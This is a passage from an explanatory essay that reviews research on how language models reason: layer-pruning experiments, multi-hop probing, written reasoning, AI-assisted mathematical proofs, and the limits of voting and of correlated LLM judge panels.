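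Some layers matter far more than others. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted the layers of Qwen3-8B one at a time and tested it on GSM8K. Layers 6, 23 and 35 stood out, and the worst deletions cut accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Within layer 35, they then disabled attention heads, the parallel units that gather information from earlier tokens. Disabling certain heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, but disabling most others made little difference. If the model were simply pooling many noisy votes, it would not depend so heavily on any one of them. But layer 35 is the last in the network, where damage can spoil the output whatever the earlier layers have computed, so layers 6 and 23 are better evidence of specialised reasoning steps.

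In one study, retraining only partly repaired the damage from removing layers, which suggests that the remaining layers could not easily take over the missing work. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the original models. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required writing out an answer.

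Even retraining on GSM8K's practice problems did not restore the pruned models' original scores on the test. Pruning cut Llama's score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral-7B scored 46.1% before pruning and 11.3% after retraining.

The pruned models made elementary mistakes. One correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens laying six eggs a day, but then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. In code, pruned models left brackets unbalanced and used undefined variables. To check whether long answers were to blame, Shrestha and colleagues asked questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and looked only at the first token of the reply. Deleting one layer near the middle of Llama still lowered its accuracy substantially. However, deleting a single layer usually had little effect on summaries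 of news articles.

A model called Minitron received far more retraining. Its developers removed half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and trained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. Minitron got 13% of the single-digit questions right, compared with 58% for the original model and 10% for guessing. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive only, because Minitron's developers pruned it differently and reported better results after further stages of training. These experiments also tested networks that had learned to work with all their layers. A shallower network trained from scratch might learn the same arithmetic.

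### Why the tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score answers. A likelihood test takes the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability, while a generation test has the model write the answer. Song and colleagues applied both to the same MMLU questions, deleting the same layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Under likelihood scoring, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops in scores.

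A model that can barely produce language can still pass a likelihood test. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B, choosing them by their effect either on ordinary web text or on commonsense questions. The results below are averages over three collections of text and six sets of questions. Guessing would score about 38% on the questions.

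| Qwen3-8B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Nine layers removed, chosen on web text | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Nine layers removed, chosen on commonsense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

The two pruned models have nearly the same accuracy, even though the second is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 54,000 equally likely ones. To answer correctly, it only has to rank the right option above a few others, even if it assigns a low probability to all of them.

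Long answers also let small errors build up. Suppose a model carries out every step of a calculation correctly until pruning makes it fail on 1% of steps. Its score on single-step questions falls from 100% to 99%, which most researchers would call harmless. But if each step depends on the last and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, it solves a 100-step problem with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a 500-step problem less than 1% of the time. Even if the model corrects half its mistakes, it solves only about 61% of the 100-step problems. Pruning may also weaken this self-correction. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, removing one layer from s1.1-7B reduced the average number of times it checked its work on an AIME problem from 2.2 to 0.9.

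Accumulated slips cannot be the whole explanation, as the single-digit arithmetic shows. Repeated attempts provide another check. If random slips hold a model's success rate to 37%, at least one of 32 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With two or more layers removed, the model still solved far fewer problems than the original. Either slips had become so frequent that hardly any attempt on some problems could succeed, or the model had lost the ability to solve them. Majority voting could not have closed the gap, because it can only select an answer that at least one attempt has produced.

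Which layers look redundant depends on the calibration, meaning the text and measure researchers use to choose them. When Kim, Yun and colleagues chose layers by their effect on web text, they mostly removed a run of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the network. When they used commonsense questions, the removed layers were more scattered. They conclude that redundancy is not a fixed property of a model. However, they changed the text and the measure together, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference, and they ran each condition only once.

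*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes two tests of redundancy that researchers often treat as one. Replacement copies one layer over another, so the first runs twice and the second not at all. Interchange swaps the positions of two layers, so both still run. Interchangeable voters should pass both tests, since any voter could stand in for another and the order of voting would not matter.

Llama-3.1-8B came close to this. Replacement changed its predictions very little for 27 of its 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and interchange changed them even less. In Qwen3-8B, no pair met even Garcia's looser standard for replacement, though many layers could be interchanged with little effect. Those layers seem to do different jobs whose order is unimportant, so they are more like specialists than voters answering the same question.

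The choice of test mattered for Qwen3-8B. Removing three layers chosen by the interchange test raised its perplexity by 10%, while removing three chosen by the replacement test raised it by 48%. For Llama, the increases were 40% and 39%, respectively. Llama's layers resembled one another more than Qwen3-8B's did, yet removing three of them raised perplexity more than removing the three that the interchange test chose for Qwen3-8B. Layers can be similar without being dispensable, because the network may need all of their updates to move the vector far enough.

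The effect of removing one layer also does not reliably predict the effect of removing several. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that removing layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively. If these effects simply multiplied, removing all three would raise it by 18%, but the measured increase was 22%. Garcia also found that the gap between the replacement and interchange tests widened during the training of two Pythia models. Training apparently made replacing one layer with another more harmful than swapping the two.

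## Tests of multi-step reasoning

Deleting layers shows which tasks a network can no longer do, but not what the missing layers computed. Questions that combine several facts test the mechanism claim more directly. Researchers know which intermediate results a step-by-step solution needs, so they can look for those results inside the network and check whether the answer depends on them. The strictest tests allow only a single pass, so the model must give its answer as the next token, without writing anything first. Models that can write at length now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which is evidence about reliability as well as mechanism.

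### Family stories of increasing length

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use more layers on harder questions. They gave the models short family stories such as "Ann has a son called Ben. Ben has a daughter called Cara. Therefore, Cara is Ann's", where the correct continuation is "granddaughter". Each story linked two to ten relations, with 100 stories of each length, and every answer was a single token. The models ranged from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

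The first method was an early readout, which converts the vector from an intermediate layer directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. In all the models, family words came to dominate the predictions about two thirds of the way through the network. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and did poorly on stories of every length.

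Their second method, causal patching, follows information from word to word. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", and kept the stories in which this changed the model's answer. Then, as in the Space Needle experiment, they restored the original vectors one at a time and checked whether the original answer came back. If restoring the vector at the changed word no longer brings back the answer after layer 10, the information has already moved to other words by then. In longer stories the information generally moved at earlier layers, so the models used more of the network to combine relations.

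Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence. They patched about 30 stories for each model and length, and included stories whether or not the model had answered correctly. Longer stories may also need fewer dependent steps than their length suggests. The family trees had only three generations, so long stories contained many sibling relations, which often leave the answer unchanged (a brother's brother is usually another brother). Still, the results partly contradict those of Hu and colleagues, who had found no consistent link between difficulty and the share of layers in use. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed this link because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely.

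Training GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories made the evidence clearer. When training adjusted every parameter, the answers to longer stories emerged in later layers, especially in the larger models. These networks had apparently learned to work through a story layer by layer, but they lost their general command of language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in their training. Training only the attention steps preserved the models' language and generalized to the longer stories. The early readouts of these models showed no delay for harder stories, though patching showed that they too used more layers to combine longer chains.

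Curth and colleagues suggest that a network which already uses its full depth on familiar lengths has no layers left for longer ones. They also think that general language ability limits how many layers a model can use for reasoning, since the early layers join word fragments. If so, ordinary training leaves fewer layers for composition but does not prevent it.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate fact

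If a network answers in steps, the intermediate facts should appear before the answer. Asked for the capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands, it should represent Tanzania before Dodoma. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for this order in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions that combined two, three or four real facts. They analysed the questions that a model answered correctly and for which it also gave each separate fact correctly. To read a vector, they copied it into a placeholder in another prompt and checked which names the model then produced.

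The table gives the average layer of Llama 3 at which each name first became readable. The researchers read the first intermediate fact at the name of the question's subject ("Kilimanjaro") and the final answer at the question's last token.

| Facts combined | First intermediate fact | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-fact questions, the intermediate fact became readable before the answer, as expected, but on four-fact questions the answer came first. GPT-J didn't reverse the order between these two positions, but both models reversed it at the last token of four-fact questions. At that token, GPT-J's final answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average, and its first intermediate fact at layer 13.0.

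Earlier evidence that models reason in order came mostly from two-fact questions, where this reversal is absent. *Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that early layers recall many names associated with the question's words and that later attention layers select the one that fits. Disrupting this early recall made the right answer less likely, particularly in the weaker model and on questions that combined more facts, so the early appearance of the answer is not just a by-product.

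This is the best support for the noisy-voters picture from single-pass tests, because pooled associations can produce an answer without first determining the intermediate fact. The support is limited, though, because a name readable at layer 4 may be only one of several candidates that later layers check in a more orderly way. The network might also represent an intermediate fact in a form the method cannot decode into a name.

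The models' success rates are also what one would expect if some answers came from association instead of a chain of steps. When Llama 3 knew every separate fact, it correctly answered 59% of questions that combined two facts, 41% of those that combined three and 41% of those that combined four. If each additional fact brought the same independent risk of failure, its success rate would fall from 59% to about 35% and then 21%. GPT-J's rates of 44%, 27% and 19% also fall more slowly than this rule predicts. However, the longer questions may simply have been easier to guess.

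### Known facts that do not combine

A model can answer questions about two separate facts perfectly and still be unable to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The models learned to answer questions such as "When was X born?" and "Who is Y's closest friend?" They then had to give the birthday of Y's closest friend in a single pass.

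After training on the biographies alone, a GPT-2 model correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts and about 1% of questions that combined facts. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. The researchers then divided the people into two groups and added text that combined facts about the first group only. The results below come from a version with a Llama-style design. "Exposed" people were in the first group but not in the later practice questions.

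| Extra text about the first group | Single facts, unexposed people | Combined facts, exposed people | Combined facts, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts in sentences that name the friend | 92% | 2% | 2% |
| Combined facts in sentences that do not name the friend | 91% | 69% | 2% |
| Combined facts in a database-like format, friend not named | 99% | 77% | 1% |

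The models could learn to answer new questions about people whose facts they had seen in combination (third column), but this skill never transferred to other people, even when the models knew 99% of the separate facts (last column). Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations specific to each person, not a reusable method of combining facts. The models never answered more than 2% of the questions that joined three facts in any condition.

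The experiment also bears on the credit claim, because changing the text achieved something on this task that using six times as many parameters did not. But the networks were small, and their artificial world had only two kinds of relationship. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether ordinary text, where related facts often occur near each other, gives large models enough exposure. Llama 3 scored 59% on two-fact questions, which shows that larger models do combine many facts about the real world. The score doesn't show whether those facts had already appeared together in their training text.

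### Partial rules and intermediate steps

Studies of individual components give two accounts of how models calculate that seem to conflict. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models did simple sums using a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each followed a narrow rule, such as responding when the result fell within a certain range or had a certain remainder, and together these rules explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers found no general procedure like the one children learn at school.

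A collection of partial rules resembles a vote but need not work by cancelling noise. Suppose the right result is 158. One rule favours numbers from 150 to 179, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 155 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Each rule supplies different information, so a hundred copies of the first would be no better than one. Adding the rules' contributions is a simple way to combine clues, and it differs from both ensemble averaging and a sequence of dependent steps.

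The best-known evidence for real intermediate steps comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features for Texas became active and helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than finding features labelled "Texas", because changing the intermediate result changed the answer as expected if the model used that result in a second step.

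The same study also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operated alongside the two-step route. When the model added numbers, one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and later components combined the two. Partial rules and intermediate steps can therefore coexist in one network and even in one answer. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples can't show how common either process is.

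*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) adds evidence for the step-by-step side. It reports that when DeepSeek V3 solved short systems of equations in a single pass, the starting values became readable in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. A model cannot recall the solution to a newly invented system of equations by association, as it can a famous capital. This may be why the expected order appears here but not in the four-fact questions.

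Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for layers that represent a rule separately from the words that express it. They used patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which have the same structure but no words in common. A simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in one set of words also recognised them in the other, and did so best with the updates from the middle layers. In roughly the same layers, it became harder to tell which word the model had just read.

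They also ranked attention heads by how much each one's activity seemed to combine information rather than preserve it. In Gemma3-12B-IT, disabling the highest-ranked heads reduced reasoning accuracy the most, disabling random heads reduced it less, and disabling the heads that mainly preserved information reduced it the least. This specialisation is hard to explain if all components estimate the same thing. However, recognising a four-word pattern is far simpler than carrying out a long argument, and a head can be important without computing an intermediate result.

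### What written steps add

Fixed depth limits how many dependent steps a transformer can take in one pass, and writing the steps down removes this limit. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small networks on logic puzzles to compare answering directly with writing out the deductions first. Given facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C", the networks had to decide whether a statement followed. The proofs in training took up to six steps.

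The puzzles contained clues that could help a network guess the answer without reasoning through the puzzle. For example, statements that the text mentioned often were more likely to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43. To remove this clue, Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation to 0.08. Within the training range, the added pairs improved direct answers only if the network also learned to write out proofs of the same puzzles. Without such clues, a network that learned only direct answers seems to have had few other ways to solve the puzzles.

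Training on written proofs as well as direct answers raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of about 19 percentage points on puzzles of up to six steps. Eight-layer networks were still less accurate when they answered directly than when they wrote out the steps, but at 128 layers the two methods were about equally accurate. It was also easier to read off which intermediate statements were provable in the deeper networks. So extra layers can compute more intermediate results, although Csordás and colleagues found little sign of this in models trained on general text.

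That success did not extend to proofs longer than those used in training. On puzzles that needed seven to twelve steps, written reasoning did better than direct answers. The advantage may be greater in general-purpose models, since Vompa and Tammet note that current open models do well on symbolic reasoning with a chain of thought but worse when they answer directly. Their own networks are a favourable case for direct answers because they use a small vocabulary and special labels for facts and rules, and were trained to make direct and written reasoning agree.

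Reinforcement learning makes written reasoning more reliable by strengthening the chains of reasoning that reach right answers. Unlike voting, this can work even when right answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and makes one particular mistake in 60%. A majority vote will nearly always choose the mistake, but a grader can pick out the 5%, and training on those attempts can make them the usual result. Vompa and Tammet cite a study in which reinforcement learning mainly preserved, rather than widened, the range of problems the original model could sometimes solve, and they saw the same in their own tests. If they are right, much of the gain comes from producing good chains of reasoning more consistently. Nobody has shown whether this also holds for the strongest models, which are trained for much longer.

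### Proofs of open problems

Mathematical research tests much longer written reasoning, on questions whose answers are not in any textbook. In February 2026, OpenAI used a model to attempt First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the model's proofs have a high chance of being correct. The company initially thought the model's proof of the second problem was probably right too, but changed its mind after outside experts examined it.

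By August, an internal version of OpenAI's next model had produced new results on ten open problems in fields from geometry to quantum computing. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the text it generated to find all the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

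On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release, 722 manuscripts of results from an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems.

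Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. But answering one prompt involves many passes through the model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took an average of about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro. In that time the model could write, check and revise a long chain of reasoning.

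The most famous result came on November 20, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four kinds of check:

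1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

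There is also a formal proof, relative to set theory, that two of the checkers cannot accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Claude and researchers at Anthropic produced a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the first, which also passed the checks. So the length of the first version was a poor guide to how much reasoning the theorem needs.

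The source of this confidence matters for the reliability claim. Several checkers agreed, but each tested the proof step by step rather than giving a noisy estimate of whether the theorem was true. Mathematicians could accept the result before they understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the argument still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright, using the Lean code as support instead.

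### Voting, search and human guidance

A proof that nobody has written cannot be the most common answer in a model's training text, and a poll of mathematicians could not have supplied it because none of them had one. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a different proof of over 900 pages and had shared it with colleagues months earlier, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that by Masullo's own account the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems, so it could not have given Claude a finished proof to copy.

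The results count strongly against the idea that language models succeed with little sophisticated reasoning. A long proof is compositional almost by definition, because a lemma proved early becomes a premise later. Alpöge's work also drew on very recent mathematics. The timeline Mowshowitz summarises runs from a result OpenAI announced on October 6 to a generalised form of the hypothesis on November 16.

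These proofs do not rule out averaging within a single pass. Layers that only pooled rough estimates could still produce a long argument by building on what the model had already written. The claim that layers pool estimates could therefore be true of many individual predictions but not of the argument as a whole. Only measurements inside the network can show how much composition happens in each pass, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published any for the models that found these proofs.

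Even a model that predicts accurately is unlikely to complete a long argument correctly without some way of catching errors. If a proof had 10,000 dependent steps and the model got each one right 99.9% of the time, it would complete the whole proof without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. If a proof checker could test each step and the model could retry the failures, it would need only about ten extra attempts at individual steps to produce a correct proof.

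A proof checker accepts every valid step, including useless ones, so checking cannot replace good suggestions. Suppose a proof has 100 stages, and each stage allows ten valid steps, only one of which leads to the goal. A blind search would face 10^100 sequences, far too many for any computer. The model has to rank the promising steps highly or find a better route. Search and verification contribute to success, but they work only if the model's suggestions are already much better than chance.

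Commentators dispute how much credit belongs to the human collaborator. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, shaped the work over several months. Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, supports both sides. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and writes, "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". Claude then contributed dozens of ideas that Alpöge found astonishing. In one case, a chain of mathematical operations called theta lifts had to serve as an ingredient that was hard to find among the whole numbers, and Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X.

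Human guidance explains much less of the October results, most of which began with one prompt. People mainly chose the problems and judged the output. With about 4,000 problems, the model also had many chances to get ones it could solve, so its successes do not show that it could solve a typical open problem. Some of the manuscripts were also wrong. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, and readers have to judge the others in the usual way.

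Williams says the ability behind such proofs may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. ARC-AGI-3 tests something different, using interactive puzzle games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, which ARC Prize confirmed in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

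A vote over existing text seems unlikely to reveal the rules of an unfamiliar game, so this result also suggests reasoning that builds on what the model has just learned. But Astra achieved the perfect score in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so nearly 30 percentage points depended on how the testers connected the model to the games rather than on scale or network architecture.

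## Experiments with polling one model or many

The claim that averaging makes answers trustworthy is easiest to test when each voter is a complete answer, because researchers can then count the votes and measure how often the voters are wrong together. These polls provide little evidence about how a network computes each answer or whether scale explains its abilities.

### Where repeated sampling helps

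Self-consistency samples several chains of thought from one model, usually at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0 so that they differ, and takes the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 56.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems with one chain and 74.4% with a vote over 40. Sampling more than 40 chains added little. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports a typical gain of 5–20% on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

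Arithmetic suits this method because correct solutions all end in the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. The right answer can therefore get the most votes even when most of the chains are wrong.

Voting lowers accuracy when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, voting lowers the chance of a right answer on most hard science problems. The overall score may still not fall, because large gains on a few problems can outweigh small losses on many. But a user would need to know which problems to vote on, and neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about each word identified them.

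Voting may help less when models reason better. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from models whose reasoning mode could be switched on or off without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with unlimited possible answers, the models produced 43–65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. This is probably because reasoning removes the random slips that a vote would have cancelled, leaving mistakes that the model makes consistently. Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, similarly found that techniques of this kind often help weaker models substantially but not stronger ones.

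### Numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, the equivalent of a vote is the median, which Galton used for the guesses about the ox. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. They sampled 30 answers to each question and compared several ways of combining them. The table shows the average error as a multiple of the true number, so 0.49 means the estimates were off by 49% on average. "One answer" is the model's reply at temperature 0.

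| | One answer | Most common answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 29.16 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.55 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Human volunteers | – | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

The median did best because a few absurd answers barely affect it. One model gave 30 different answers to the question about marbles in a cup, ranging from 0 to 73,384, so no answer was the most common. The median was 81, fairly close to the true number of 62. GPT-4 made fewer wild guesses, so the median helped it little, and repeated sampling could not remove its remaining error of about 100%.

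Chuang and colleagues also asked for predictions, such as Ford's sales in the second quarter of 2024. Most models' median answers were off by 8–10%. Each question supplied the figure for an earlier period, and simply repeating that figure would have been off by about 8.5% on average. Taking the median seems to have guarded against absurd answers without adding much predictive ability.

Taking the median also failed to remove a shared bias. When the researchers asked for Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 vote in each US state, the medians from one Llama 2 model implied 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. The median was still closer to the actual result than the other methods. In a further test on the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median helped less consistently.

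Different models may have biases that partly cancel. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked three models to estimate the weights of people and small objects, and the prices of products, from photographs. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third too high, so the median was closer than any single model's estimate. With one answer from each model at temperature 0, the median beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Sampling each model repeatedly at higher temperatures took more queries and gave no significant further benefit.

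### Yes-or-no questions without a check

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether polling makes models more truthful when no program can check the answer. They used five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions:

- 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge
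- 100 from BoolQ, a set of factual questions
- 100 from Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense
- 100 from Predict-the-Future, about events after the models' training

For each kind of prompt, they drew 25 samples per question from each model at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0. They then compared five ways of choosing an answer, including taking a simple majority, taking the answer with the highest reported confidence, weighting votes by reported confidence, and weighting votes by how popular the model predicted each answer would be.

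The fifth, called the surprisingly popular rule, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. On average, people predict 92% support for Philadelphia, but it gets only 80%, so the rule correctly picks Harrisburg, the minority answer. This works only if some voters know the truth and also know that most others do not.

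The table gives accuracy at temperature 1.0, averaged over the models with published results on each set (four for Com2Sense, five for the others).

| | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 20% | 72% | 64% | 51% |
| Majority | 19% | 74% | 46% | 50% |
| Most confident answer | 16% | 72% | 48% | 52% |
| Weighted by confidence | 16% | 74% | 46% | 51% |
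| Weighted by expected popularity | 19% | 72% | 44% | 49% |
| Surprisingly popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

No rule improved on a single answer by more than about two percentage points on any set. Individual models sometimes gained more, but not reliably. Weighting by expected popularity raised Gemma-3-4B's score on HLE by 10 points and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 9.

The large drop on Com2Sense is hard to attribute to voting alone. For a vote to do so much worse than single answers, the models would have to be almost evenly split on many questions, and repeating the poll would then often change the result. But switching between the two temperatures reversed the majority in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. The scoring may have contributed, because the researchers excluded unclear replies from the vote and counted ties as "false".

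The test was also hard for polling. When a question has only two options, all wrong votes go to the same answer, so voting loses the advantage it has in arithmetic, where wrong votes can split among many answers. HLE's questions were chosen because leading models got them wrong, which helps explain why these models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 questions or fewer in each set, the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points. It is therefore good evidence against large, dependable gains on such questions, but not against small ones.

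Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether shared knowledge caused the agreement by giving the models random strings of characters and asking for random choices in response. No answer was correct, so neither shared knowledge nor a shared false belief could explain any agreement. The models still agreed more often than chance would predict, which the researchers attribute to biases in the models' parameters. The experiment shows that models can share tendencies to choose certain answers as well as beliefs, but it does not measure how much these tendencies contribute to errors on real questions.

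The models were also better at predicting how others would vote than at judging whether their own answers were right. This explains why confidence was a poor guide, since it rose with an answer's popularity almost as much as with its accuracy. The summary of the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, states that polling usually does not improve truthfulness, whereas the original abstract states that it cannot.

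### Nine judges worth about two

Many developers use panels of language models to grade other models' work, assuming that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

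The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated how independent judges would have done by measuring each judge's error rates at three levels of difficulty and simulating independent votes with those rates. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but the expected number would have been fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

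The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of voters then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth less than 2.6.

The judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. That rate is lower than independence would predict, because nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than majority verdicts on the other pairs, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

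Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people who labelled them also disagreed, but ambiguity cannot be the main explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only about 2.7 independent ones. Ten human labels were worth about 5.8 independent labels on the full set.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

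The best single judge did about as well as the panel on these sentences and clearly better on two similar sets, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (A 15-model vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also scored below the best single model, 84.3% versus 90.5%.) However, Kohli identified the best judge by looking at the correct answers. Someone without those answers might choose a worse judge, and a panel can still protect against that.

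More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among the most accurate judges they tested. These judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among the panels they tried, those that mixed such judges with open models had the largest effective size and the most accurate majorities.

### An error floor and the cost of mistakes

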